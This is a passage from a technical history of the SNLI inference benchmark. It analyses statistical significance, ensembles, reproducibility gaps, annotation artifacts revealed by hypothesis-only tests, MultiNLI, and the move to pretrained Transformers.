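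The best single model came from Kim, Kang and Kwak (2018), in *Semantic Sentence Matching with Densely-connected Recurrent and Co-attentive Information*. Their network, DRCN, stacks five BiLSTM layers. For each word, the input to layer l is

x(l) = [h(l−1); a(l−1); x(l−1)],

where h is the output of the layer below, a is the attention-weighted average of the other sentence, and x(l−1) is what the layer below itself received. Because each input contains the previous one, the top layer still has access to the original word embeddings and to the alignments from every level. The vectors would keep growing, so a small network called an autoencoder compresses them to 200 numbers, and training penalises it if the original can't be rebuilt from the short version. Without the autoencoder the model had three times as many parameters and scored 88.7%, a difference of about 20 pairs.

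### Sentence encoders narrow the gap

Models that encode each sentence separately kept improving. The best scored 84.6% in July 2016. The leaderboard lists several from 2017 and 2018 at 86.0% to 86.8%, and one from 2018 at 87.4%. The total rise of 2.8 points, or about 275 pairs, was three times the gain of the attention models. The gap between the best single models of the two kinds shrank from 3.4 points to 1.5.

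Cross-sentence attention still helped about as much as before within a given design. When Kim and colleagues removed it from DRCN, along with a flag that marks words found in both sentences, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 86.5%. CAFE loses 2.6 points without cross-sentence attention. These losses are close to the three points that attention added to Cheng and colleagues' smallest LSTMN in 2016. The encoders caught up through other changes, such as deeper stacks of BiLSTMs and better pooling, while similar effort improved the attention models only slightly.

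### Why ensembles score higher

A network's parameters start as random numbers, so two training runs of the same design can label some pairs differently. An ensemble runs several of these networks and averages their probabilities or takes a vote. Kim and colleagues trained DRCN eight times from different starting points, and Gong and colleagues took the majority vote of several runs of DIIN.

Voting helps on pairs that runs usually, but not always, label correctly. Suppose that each run gets a certain pair right 70% of the time, and that the runs which get it wrong all choose the same wrong label. A majority vote of nine runs is then right 90% of the time. If each run is right only 30% of the time, the vote lowers this to 10%. Ensembles are more accurate overall because good models have more pairs of the first kind than of the second.

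Ensembles gained about one point because their members mostly fail on the same pairs. If three models were each right 88% of the time and their errors were independent, at least two would be right on 96% of pairs. *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* gives figures for ESIM and the parse-tree model that Chen and colleagues combined with it. At least one of the two is right on 91.7% of the test pairs, so both are wrong on 8.3%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1.5%.

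The gain from an ensemble therefore reflects how much a design's answers change from run to run, and every design in the table benefits. The gains average 0.9 points, the same as the whole rise in single models from DIIN to DRCN. BiMPM has the lowest single score in the table, yet its ensemble is within 0.1 points of the best single model. An ensemble record is weak evidence about its architecture unless rival designs are also tested in ensembles of the same size, and these ensembles differ in both size and makeup. Judging by the parameter counts, BiMPM's has four members, while DRCN's has eight. Ghaeini and colleagues' ensemble has six, three of which use different activation functions or numbers of readings, and members that did better on the development set got more weight.

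### What 9,824 test pairs can resolve

The test pairs are a sample of all the pairs that the same workers could have written from such captions. Another sample would have given each model a slightly different score. For a model with true accuracy p and n test pairs, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.88 × 0.12/9,824) ≈ 0.0033,

or 0.33 percentage points. A score of 88.0% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of about 87.4% to 88.6%, using the usual 95% range of 1.96 standard errors either way.

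If two models were scored on separately drawn test sets, each score would have its own sampling error. The standard error of the difference would be √2 times that of a single score, or 0.46 points, so the scores would have to differ by about 0.9 points to be significantly different at the 95% level. By this standard, ESIM at 88.0% and DRCN at 88.9% are only just distinguishable, and no two models from DIIN to DMAN in the table can be distinguished.

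This is too strict for SNLI, however, because all the models took the same test. If the sample happens to contain many easy pairs, every model benefits, and the difference between two models hardly changes. A paired test makes use of this. It ignores the pairs that both models get right or both get wrong, since those say nothing about which model is better. Let b be the number of pairs that only the first model gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. If the models are equally good, each of these b + c pairs is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss, and the difference b − c has a standard deviation of √(b + c). The test statistic is

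z = (b − c)/√(b + c).

A value beyond about 2 in either direction would be surprising for equally good models.

### A paired test of ESIM and the tree model

Chen and colleagues did not publish this calculation, but three of their figures are enough for it. ESIM alone scored 88.0%, the tree model alone scored 87.8%, and at least one was right on 91.7%. Subtraction gives the rest:

| Outcome | Share of test pairs |
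|---|---|
| Both right | 84.1% |
| Only ESIM right | 91.7 − 87.8 = 3.9% |
| Only the tree model right | 91.7 − 88.0 = 3.7% |
| Both wrong | 8.3% |

One model is right and the other wrong on 7.6% of the test set, or about 747 pairs. The net difference in ESIM's favour is 0.2%, or about 20 pairs. So

z ≈ 20/√747 ≈ 0.7.

If the two models were equally good, ESIM would still lead by at least this much roughly one time in four. Rounding in the published scores can't change the conclusion much, because even an unrounded difference of 0.3 points would give a z of only about 1.1.

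Chen and colleagues, however, reported that ESIM differs significantly from every other model in their ablation table, including the tree model, at the 99% level of a one-tailed paired t-test. A paired t-test on right and wrong answers gives almost the same value as the formula above, and the 99% level requires a value of 2.33. With 747 disputed pairs, ESIM would need to lead the tree model by about 64 pairs, or 0.65 points. They don't state which values they paired. A test on other values, such as the models' probabilities, might give a different result, but it would not show that ESIM labels more pairs correctly.

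The same numbers are stronger evidence of a gain for HIM, the average of the two models. When both models choose the same label, the average chooses it too, so HIM can differ from ESIM only where the two models disagree. Apart from rare cases in which both models are wrong and the average is right, there are at most about 747 pairs that only one of HIM and ESIM gets right. HIM gets about 59 more pairs right than ESIM, so z is at least about 2.2. The gain from averaging is probably real, even though neither model is measurably better than the other.

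If two models disagree as often as ESIM and its tree counterpart do, their accuracies must differ by about 0.55 points to be significant in a paired test at the 95% level. The full rise from ESIM to DRCN is significant, with z about 3.2, if these two models disagree that often. The steps between neighbours in the table, from DIIN downwards, are all 0.3 points or less, which is too small to be significant. Researchers could rarely run this test because it needs each model's answer to every pair. Chen and colleagues gave this as the reason they could not compare ESIM with other groups' models.

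Ghaeini and colleagues also reported very strong statistical significance for very small differences. They removed parts of DR-BiLSTM one at a time and got p < 0.001 on a chi-square test for every change, including one that lowered development accuracy by 0.18 points, or about 18 pairs. A paired test would reach that level only if the two versions differed in correctness on no more than about 30 pairs in the whole set, which is implausible for two separately trained networks. They describe the test in a footnote as a comparison of the models' outputs. Two models can choose different labels and be equally accurate, so the p-values may not reflect differences in accuracy.

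Results for particular kinds of pairs are even less certain. On pairs with a negation, DR-BiLSTM scored 85.7% and ESIM 82.2%, which Ghaeini and colleagues took as a sign that their model, DR-BiLSTM, understands complex pairs better. But only about 206 pairs, or 2.1% of the test set, contain a negation, so the 3.5-point lead amounts to seven pairs.

### Training the same model again

A significance test compares two trained networks, each with its own random start, settings and stopping point. Researchers usually want to know whether one design is better than another, so they also need to consider how much results vary between training runs. Even within a single run, the accuracy of Bowman and colleagues' 2015 LSTM moved by up to 0.5 points between checks.

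Rebuilt models show larger gaps. Lan and Xu got 87.0% with ESIM, one point below the published score. Williams, Nangia and Bowman also trained ESIM for *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* and got 86.7%. The three ESIM scores span 1.3 points, more than the whole rise during the plateau. Lan and Xu also scored below the published results when they rebuilt the parse-tree model (86.4%, down from 87.8%) and its combination with ESIM (87.1%, down from 88.6%). Adding the tree model to ESIM gained them 0.1 points, compared with 0.6 for Chen and colleagues.

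Wang and Jiang's version of word-by-word attention scored 82.6%, against 83.5% for the original. They deliberately changed the word embeddings, the vector size and the link between the two LSTMs, so the gap is not pure chance.

The most detailed account concerns DIIN. Mirakyan, Hambardzumyan and Khachatrian (2018), in *Natural Language Inference over Interaction Space*, a reproducibility report that shares its main title with the original paper, rebuilt the model from its description, at first without knowing that the code was public. Their test accuracy went up and down as they learned more:

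| Version | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Own guesses for missing settings | 84.48% |
| Settings supplied by Gong and colleagues | 82.21% |
| Learning rate and convolutional network corrected | 86.38% |
| Two more dropout layers, found in the code | 86.31% |
| Own sequence of three training methods | 87.27% |
| Published score | 88.0% |

The correct settings at first made the model worse, because the rebuilt network still had the wrong learning rate and lacked one of its blocks. The best version scored 0.7 points below the published 88.0%, but it is not quite the published model, because Mirakyan and colleagues changed how it trains. The version that followed the paper more closely scored 1.6 points below. The published score may still be correct. Mirakyan and colleagues got 88.28% on the development set with the original code, but had no saved model to try on the test set.

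One remaining difference was how often each group checked the model during training. Both kept the version with the best development accuracy, but Mirakyan and colleagues checked it every 7,849 training steps, while the original code checks every 1,000 steps and more often as accuracy rises. More frequent checks give more chances to select a version that scored well by luck. If accuracy at each check varied independently around a fixed level with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of ten checks would be almost half a point above that level on average. Part of this advantage would disappear on the test set, but perhaps not all, since some of the variation reflects real changes in the network.

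Almost all the rebuilt models score lower than the originals. They may have been tuned less, or the original groups may have tried many settings and runs and published the best result. Gong and colleagues, for example, chose DIIN's settings by the best development run. The two explanations are hard to separate without a list of all the runs each group tried.

### Choosing models on a public test set

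SNLI's test labels come with the download, so anyone can score a model on them as often as they like. A group could try twenty versions and publish the one with the highest test score, and readers couldn't tell. Even if every group uses the test set only once, the published scores are still selected, because a new design that scores 87.9% is harder to publish than one that scores 88.9%. The Stanford NLP Group invites new entries on its page only from papers that match or beat the best result so far.

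If ten models had the same true accuracy, and any two of them disagreed as often as ESIM and the tree model do, the best of the ten would score about 0.3 points above their average on a test set of this size by luck alone. With a hundred such models, the best would score about half a point above the average.

The table has seven models between 88.3% and 88.9%, a span of 0.6 points. Seven equally good models would span about 0.5 points on average by chance, so these scores are roughly what we would expect if nobody had made progress between the first model and the last. The ranking within this group therefore carries almost no information. The models may still differ in quality, and the leaderboard's preference for high scores makes the real spread of models look narrower than it was.

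The development scores give some evidence that researchers have not, over time, fitted their models heavily to the SNLI test set. DR-BiLSTM scored 88.69% on the development pairs and 88.5% on the test pairs, and its ensemble scored 89.22% and 89.3%. Mirakyan and colleagues found differences of at most about half a point between the two sets, and one of their models did better on the test set. Researchers openly tune their models on the development set, so if the models were badly overfitted to it, test scores should be clearly lower.

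This check is weaker for the test set, because the two scores would still match if choices by many groups had inflated both by similar amounts. A direct test would require scoring the old models on new pairs from the same kind of workers and captions. Without that, the best guide is the size of the selection effect. Luck of a few tenths of a point could account for much of the rise from 88.0% to 88.9%, but not for the rise from 78% to 88%.

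### MultiNLI

By April 2017, before most of the models in the table existed, Williams, Nangia and Bowman thought SNLI had become too easy to separate strong models. They wrote in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that the best model was within a few points of human accuracy, with "limited room left for fine-grained comparisons between models". They blamed the narrow range of the captions. Ghaeini and colleagues later quoted a human estimate of 87.7%, which their model had passed.

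The Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, or MultiNLI, was created as a replacement for SNLI. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten sources that include telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. Workers wrote the hypotheses much as they had for SNLI. In one pair, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian", the hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", and the label is neutral. The premises average 22.3 words, against 14.1 in SNLI. About 28% of the development pairs contain a modal verb such as "might" or "should", compared with less than 1% in SNLI.

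In tests by Williams, Nangia and Bowman, ESIM scored 86.7% on SNLI and 72.2% on MultiNLI. Summed word embeddings dropped from 80.6% to 64.7%. Annotators agreed with the gold label 89.0% of the time on SNLI and 88.7% on MultiNLI. The researchers concluded that MultiNLI was much harder for models but not noticeably less consistent, which left a lot of room for improvement.

They also kept the test labels private. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition for sentence encoders on MultiNLI. Each team could submit at most two sets of answers a day for two weeks. A public scoreboard showed results on a random quarter of the test labels, and the organisers ranked each team's two best systems on the other three quarters. Tuning a system to the scoreboard would have gained a team nothing in the final ranking.

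The result also shows a problem with ensembles, which is that a team can finish first with one even if another team has a better single model. On test pairs from the same sources as the training data, the winning team's ensemble scored 74.9%, but its single model scored 73.5%, below the best single model's 74.5%.

Half of MultiNLI's test pairs come from sources that also appear in the training data ("matched"), and half come from sources that don't ("mismatched"). Several of the SNLI models have scores on both halves:

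| Model | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM, as first tested on MultiNLI | 86.7% | 72.3% | 72.1% |
| ESIM, rebuilt by Lan and Xu | 87.0% | 75.2% | 73.8% |
| DIIN | 88.0% | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| CAFE | 88.5% | 78.7% | 77.9% |
| DRCN | 88.9% | 79.1% | 78.4% |

DIIN and ESIM have the same published score on SNLI, but on the matched half of MultiNLI, DIIN leads by 6.5 points, or by 3.6 against Lan and Xu's better-trained ESIM. Gong and colleagues found that a good part of this lead came from DIIN's distinctive feature, its vectors of products. When they replaced these with ordinary one-number scores, accuracy on the matched development pairs fell from 79.2% to 75.2%. The newer models' lead on MultiNLI's hidden labels is evidence that their designs are not merely fitted to SNLI's test set.

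MultiNLI did not settle the order of the newer models, though. DIIN, CAFE and DRCN are within 0.4 points of one another on the matched half, which has about 10,000 pairs. At 79% accuracy, the standard error there is 0.41 points, slightly larger than on SNLI. MultiNLI separated ESIM from its successors because their scores were further apart on it, but it was no better than SNLI at separating models with similar scores.

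## What hypothesis-only tests revealed in 2018

In 2018 three research groups reported that a simple classifier can label about two thirds of the SNLI test pairs correctly without seeing the premise, compared with one third for random guessing. This is possible because the hypotheses contain annotation artifacts, which are patterns in how workers wrote them that give away the label. Models from 2015 to 2017 did much worse on pairs where these patterns point to the wrong label. It is harder to establish how much the models relied on the artifacts, because a high score without the premise shows only that a shortcut exists.

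### Labelling pairs without the premise

In a hypothesis-only test, researchers remove the premise from every pair, then train and test a classifier on the hypotheses alone. If the label depended only on how the two sentences relate, the classifier could do no better than always choosing the most common label. On SNLI, that would mean always choosing entailment, which would score 34.3%.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reported 67.0% accuracy on SNLI from the hypothesis alone, using fastText, an off-the-shelf program that represents a text by its words and two-word sequences. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reported 69.0% with a BiLSTM sentence encoder. Much larger pretrained models later raised the figure only a little, to 71.8% in *Adversarial NLI*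 (2019).

Even the simplest method did well. Tsuchiya, in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, got 63.3% with a Naive Bayes classifier, which picks the label y with the largest value of

P(y) · P(x₁|y) · P(x₂|y) · …,

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the words of the hypothesis. Multiplying the probabilities lets weak clues add up. Suppose that a hypothesis has two words that are each twice as common in contradictions as in entailments or neutral hypotheses. If the other words are uninformative and the labels equally common, contradiction gets a probability of 4/6, or 67%.

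These results also change how the 2015 scores look. Bowman and colleagues' classifier scored 50.4% with only BLEU, length and word overlap, so this crude comparison of the two sentences did worse than ignoring the premise. The version without pairs of two-word sequences still had the hypothesis features that fastText uses, and it scored 71.6%, less than five points above fastText.

Poliak and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets, and on six the hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest gain was on SNLI. On MultiNLI the model scored about 55%, 20 points above that baseline. It showed no gain on SICK, and Tsuchiya found the same. Like SNLI, SICK consists of scene descriptions, but its creators derived the sentences from existing ones by rules, and people only judged the pairs. This suggests that the clues in SNLI come from having people write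 the hypotheses. The evidence isn't conclusive, since SICK may have too few training pairs for a classifier to find such patterns.

### How the wording gives away the label

SNLI's workers had to write a sentence to fit each label, and reusing a method is quicker than thinking of a new one each time. Gururangan and colleagues cite a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks who talks to two men on a loading dock. For the entailment, the worker wrote that there are at least three people on the dock; for the neutral hypothesis, that the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family; and for the contradiction, that she is not taking money for them.

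Entailed hypotheses often replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument", or make a number vague with "some" or "at least". Neutral hypotheses often add a purpose, a cause or a modifier such as "tall" or "sad". Contradictions often use words like "nobody" and "no", or say that someone is sleeping, which rules out almost any activity in a photo. Cats appear in many contradictions, probably because so many photos show dogs. Gururangan and colleagues suspected that the example in the workers' instructions encouraged some of these habits, since it included animals outdoors and puppies running "to catch a stick".

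Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, measured how reliable such words are in the SNLI training data:

| Word in the hypothesis | Label it suggests | Share of hypotheses with that label |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | contradiction | 99.7% |
| cats | contradiction | 93.4% |
| naked | contradiction | 88.7% |
| vacation | neutral | 91.0% |
| favorite | neutral | 88.7% |
| outdoors | entailment | 78.8% |
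| instrument | entailment | 74.4% |

The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. In 8.8% of entailments, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs. Some workers probably wrote entailed hypotheses by just deleting words from the premise.

Bowman's 2016 check for shortcuts covered negation only in hypotheses that add a "not", a far weaker clue than "nobody". The classifiers score well because there are many clue words, none of them very common, and most hypotheses contain some clue. Bowman also co-wrote Gururangan and colleagues' 2018 paper, which reported the problem.

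### Pointwise mutual information

Gururangan and colleagues ranked the words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))].

This is the same as log [p(label | word) / p(label)], which compares the label's share among hypotheses with the word to its share among all hypotheses. For "outdoors", 78.8% of the training hypotheses are entailments. Entailments make up 33.4% of all the training pairs, so

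PMI(outdoors, entailment) = log (0.788 / 0.334) = log 2.36 ≈ 0.86,

using natural logarithms. A PMI of 0 means that the word carries no information about the label. The highest possible value here is about 1.10, for a word that occurs only with one label, and "Nobody" comes close at 1.09.

A word that occurs only five times, always in entailments, would also get a PMI of 1.10, though the pattern could easily be chance. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before calculating PMI. The rare word's counts go from 5, 0 and 0 to 105, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls to 0.03. A word that occurs 5,000 times in the same proportions as "outdoors" keeps a PMI of about 0.83. As a result, the words at the top of the list are fairly common and reliably associated with one label.

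### Scores on the hard subset

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set in two. The pairs that fastText labelled correctly form the easy subset, and the rest, about a third of the test set or 3,240 pairs, form the hard subset. They retrained three models on the ordinary SNLI training data and scored them on each part:

| Model | Full test set | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
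| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

About two thirds of each model's errors are in the hard third. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts and that earlier scores had overstated their ability to recognise entailment. The models' scores on the hard subset are still far above what the artifacts alone would give. fastText scores 0% on this subset by construction, so a model that depended on the same clues would do worse than chance there.

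The gains from better architectures mostly persist on the hard subset. DIIN leads decomposable attention by 1.8 points on the full test set and by 3.3 on the hard pairs. Tsuchiya made a similar split with the Naive Bayes classifier and compared two earlier models. Rocktäschel and colleagues' conditional encoding without attention outperformed Bowman and colleagues' LSTM, which encodes the sentences separately, by 4.6 points overall and 7.8 on the hard pairs.

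Hard pairs leave more room for improvement, so it is fairer to ask what fraction of the errors each design removed:

| Comparison | Gain on easy pairs | Gain on hard pairs | Easy errors removed | Hard errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate LSTMs to conditional encoding | 2.3 points | 7.8 points | 19% | 18% |
| Decomposable attention to ESIM | 0.2 points | 1.9 points | 3% | 6% |
| Decomposable attention to DIIN | 1.0 point | 3.3 points | 13% | 11% |

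The newer designs removed about the same fraction of errors on easy and hard examples. If they had mainly been better at exploiting clues in the hypothesis, they would have removed mostly errors on easy examples, so artifacts alone can't explain the progress from 2015 to 2017.

The hard scores in the table are only approximate. The hard subset has just 3,240 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and results also vary between training runs. Liu, Zheng and colleagues retrained some of the same models and scored them on Gururangan and colleagues' hard subset. ESIM got 75.2%, almost four points above its score in the table, and decomposable attention got 72.0%. A 2017 sentence encoder got 69.3%, so the three models ranked in the same order as on the full test set. Pretrained models later passed 80% on these pairs.

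### Changing a single word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) wrote new test pairs for *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*. They took premises from the SNLI training data and changed one word or short phrase to make each hypothesis. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" becomes "The man is holding an electric guitar", which counts as a contradiction because SNLI assumes both captions describe the same photo. All the replacement words occur in the training data, and three workers checked each pair. Estimated human accuracy is 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI by the same method.

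| Model | SNLI test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual-stacked sentence encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% |

Contradictions make up 7,164 of the 8,193 new pairs, so always answering "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any of these models. The models' most common mistake was to label contradictions as entailments. The two sentences in each pair are almost identical, which is a strong sign of entailment in the SNLI training data. ESIM labelled 99.7% of the synonym pairs correctly but only 21.0% of the pairs with different ordinal numbers, such as "fifth" and "16th", so it probably got the synonym pairs right because of the shared words.

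ESIM had learned some oppositions well, but only from repeated examples. When no contradiction in the training data had the first of two contrasting words in its premise and the second in its hypothesis, ESIM got 40.2% of the test pairs right. Accuracy rose to 70.6% for words with one to four such examples and to 98.5% for those with at least 100. ESIM scored 96.1% on colours because workers often changed a colour to write a contradiction.

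KIM is ESIM with added information from WordNet, a database that records which words are synonyms, opposites or members of the same category. It beats ESIM by 0.7 points on SNLI in this comparison, and by 17.9 on the new pairs. Two models with nearly equal SNLI scores can differ greatly in their knowledge of word meanings, because few SNLI test pairs depend on word relations that are absent from the training data. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that the new pairs are not a representative sample and recommend them only as a supplement to the original test set.

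### Do full models rely on the hypothesis?

A hypothesis-only classifier's success doesn't show how a model trained on both sentences works. ESIM's 88.0% is 21 points above fastText's hypothesis-only score, and ESIM can't have gained those points without the premise. But it could still be using shortcuts on many of the other pairs.

Tsuchiya tried to test this directly by replacing every word of the premise with an unknown-word symbol and running trained models on the result. On easy pairs, Bowman and colleagues' LSTM still got 66.0% right and the conditional-encoding model 56.7%, though chance is about 37%. Tsuchiya concluded that on these pairs the models predict the label from the hypothesis. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, object to tests of this kind because a model has never had a blank premise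 in training, so its behaviour on one may not reflect what it does with a real premise.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, changed the training instead. They estimated P(y|h), the probability of the correct label given only the hypothesis, and gave each training pair the weight

w = 1 / [(1 − ε)P(y|h) + ε],

where ε limits the largest weights. With ε = 0.1, a pair whose hypothesis gives its label away with 90% probability gets a weight of 1.1, and a pair whose hypothesis makes the correct label look only 10% likely gets 5.3. This makes the clues less useful during training. DIIN's accuracy on easy pairs fell from 93.5% to 87.3%, while on hard pairs it rose from 73.8% to 76.0%. Overall it fell from 87.0% to 83.6%. This is good evidence that the ordinary DIIN partly used the artifacts, and it suggests that they were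 worth a few points of its SNLI score. The estimate is rough because uneven weights also make training less efficient, which may account for some of the loss.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) changed the premise and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. They picked 300 SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. In one pair, a girl walks an ox in a lush green field, and the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert is a contradiction. In the new premise, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed.

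A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answers and got nearly all the new pairs wrong. RoBERTa, a pretrained model from 2019, got about 73% of them right. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that models can learn to use the premise despite artifacts in their training data. Their experiment shows this for RoBERTa, which scored 91% on SNLI, but doesn't show whether ESIM or decomposable attention would have done as well.

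Elazar and colleagues automated this idea and got more mixed results. They replaced the premise with one from a random other pair, which should make the correct label neutral, and counted how often a model changed its original answer of entailment or contradiction. Models trained on MultiNLI did so between 47% and 82% of the time, so they often kept an answer that the new premise couldn't support. Models trained on an older RTE dataset changed their answer at least 97% of the time.

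Elazar and colleagues left SNLI out because the method doesn't work well there. Random SNLI captions often mention the same sort of person, such as "a man", and readers then assume that both captions describe the same man. Only 70% of the swapped pairs they checked were neutral. Workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI and MultiNLI in much the same way, so models trained on SNLI may well rely on the hypothesis too. This seems avoidable, though. When Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs to the MultiNLI training data, one model's rate of changed answers rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

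### Doubtful labels and other shortcuts in the hard subset

Models may also score low on the hard subset because its labels are probably less reliable. A hypothesis-only classifier learns from training labels that almost all come from the writers, so it tends to predict the label the writer intended. In 6.8% of SNLI's validated pairs, the majority of annotators overruled the writer. If the classifier predicts the writer's label for such a pair, the prediction counts as an error and the pair goes into the hard subset.

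A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose fastText predicts the writer's intended label equally often for overruled pairs and other pairs, and splits its other predictions evenly between the remaining two labels. To score 67.0% overall, it must predict the intended label about 71% of the time. Overruled pairs would then make up about 18% of the hard subset and 1.5% of the easy one. A model like ESIM learned from the same training labels and may fail on these pairs for the same reason. If it failed on all of them, they would explain most of the 21-point gap between its easy and hard scores.

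The true effect must be smaller, because some writers made mistakes, such as writing a contradiction instead of a neutral hypothesis, and the wording then fits the majority's label. Gururangan and colleagues did not compare annotator agreement on the two subsets, although the corpus includes the individual votes. The mix of labels matters much less. Annotators agree least on neutral pairs, which make up 34.5% of the hard subset and 31.8% of the easy one in Tsuchiya's split.

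Hard pairs contain shortcuts too. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) added the last noun of the premise to the input of a hypothesis-only version of BERT, another pretrained model. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so with the extra word the model solved 15% of the pairs that had been hard for it. In one of them, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the premise ends with "camera". In similar training pairs, the child with the camera is smiling and the label is contradiction, though the word "camera" doesn't rule out crying. A full model can learn such combinations too, so even its score on the hard subset may overstate how well it understands the sentences.

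### Hypotheses written by language models

A language model could now write the hypotheses instead of paid workers, but this doesn't remove the artifacts. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave SNLI's original instructions to several language models and had them write new hypotheses for a third of the training premises. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone:

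| Writer of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy |
|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 72% |
| Mistral 7b | 86% |
| Llama-2 70b | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

The language models used many of the same methods as the workers. Their entailments mention people or being outdoors, their neutral hypotheses add intentions and feelings, and their contradictions put people somewhere else. The models' hypotheses are also far more repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in over 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, more than a fifth of them. About 2,500 workers with different habits wrote SNLI's hypotheses, while a single model wrote those in each new dataset, using the same instructions every time.

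GPT-4's habits are similar enough to the workers' that a classifier trained on the workers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on the workers' own. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the GPT-4 labels they checked, slightly more than for SNLI, so the labels were not the problem. They did not filter the language models' output for repeated phrases, so a more careful procedure might leave fewer clues to the label.

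## Pretrained models move past the plateau, from 2018

In 2018 a single model came close to 90% on SNLI, and in 2019 another reached 92.9%. Researchers trained these large networks on ordinary text, then fine-tuned them on SNLI. The 2019 score is 4.9 points above ESIM's 88.0%, a difference of about 480 test pairs. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so 88% was not the highest attainable score. The new models also did better on other inference tests, but they still failed on most of the pairs that people wrote to fool such models.

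### Pretrained vectors in older models

Pretraining means training a network on one task before training it on another. Most earlier SNLI models used it only for word embeddings such as GloVe, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. CoVe (2017) and ELMo (2018) instead give each word a vector that depends on the sentence around it. CoVe takes its vectors from a translation network, and ELMo takes them from LSTMs trained to predict the next or previous word.

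Researchers added these vectors to existing kinds of SNLI model, with little effect on accuracy. The Stanford NLP Group lists 88.1% for an attention model with CoVe and 88.7% for ESIM with ELMo, which is 0.7 points above ESIM alone. DRCN scored 88.9% in 2018 without CoVe or ELMo. *Explicit Contextual Semantics for Text Comprehension* (2018) gives ELMo's size as 93.6 million parameters, over 20 times that of ESIM. It also reports another 0.7 points from adding labels for who did what to whom, a much smaller addition to the model.

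The gains were probably small partly because pretraining covered only the input. The parts of ESIM that align words, compare them and combine the comparisons still started from random weights and were trained only on SNLI pairs.

### Pretraining the whole network

OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT, both from 2018, are Transformers. Their developers pretrained almost the entire network and added only a small output layer for each new task. For BERT on SNLI, the procedure is:

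1. Pretrain. Hide 15% of the words in a large body of text, and train the network to predict them from the words on both sides. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the answers.
2. Join the two sentences into one input, with a marker at the start and another after each sentence. Each word's vector also encodes its position and which sentence it belongs to.
3. Run the input through a stack of layers, each of which updates every word's vector.
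4. Apply a softmax classifier to the final vector of the start marker.
5. Fine-tune. Adjust all the parameters, old and new, on the SNLI training pairs, usually for two or three passes.

The layers use self-attention, in which every word attends to every word of the input. If xᵢ is the current vector of word i, one attention unit computes

eᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ)/√d, αᵢ = softmax(eᵢ₁, eᵢ₂, …), rᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼVxⱼ,

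where Q, K and V are parameter matrices and d is the length of the vectors Qxᵢ and Kxⱼ. Since i and j run over both sentences, the same operation relates words within a sentence and aligns words across the two. ESIM aligns the sentences once, with 112 scores for a premise of 14 words and a hypothesis of 8. The large version of BERT has 24 layers with 16 attention units each. For the same pair it computes 240,000 scores, about 86,000 of them between a premise word and a hypothesis word. Later layers can therefore base their comparisons on earlier ones.

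GPT learns to predict the next word, so each word can attend only to the words before it. The premise comes first, so attention between the two sentences runs only from the hypothesis to the premise. GPT still scored 89.9%, one point above DRCN and almost level with DRCN's ensemble.

The Stanford NLP Group lists these scores:

| Model | Year | Approach | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2018 | Fine-tuned Transformer | 89.9% |
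| SJRC | 2019 | BERT with labels for who did what to whom | 91.3% |
| MT-DNN | 2019 | BERT trained on several tasks together | 91.6% |
| SemBERT | 2019 | BERT with a richer form of such labels | 91.9% |
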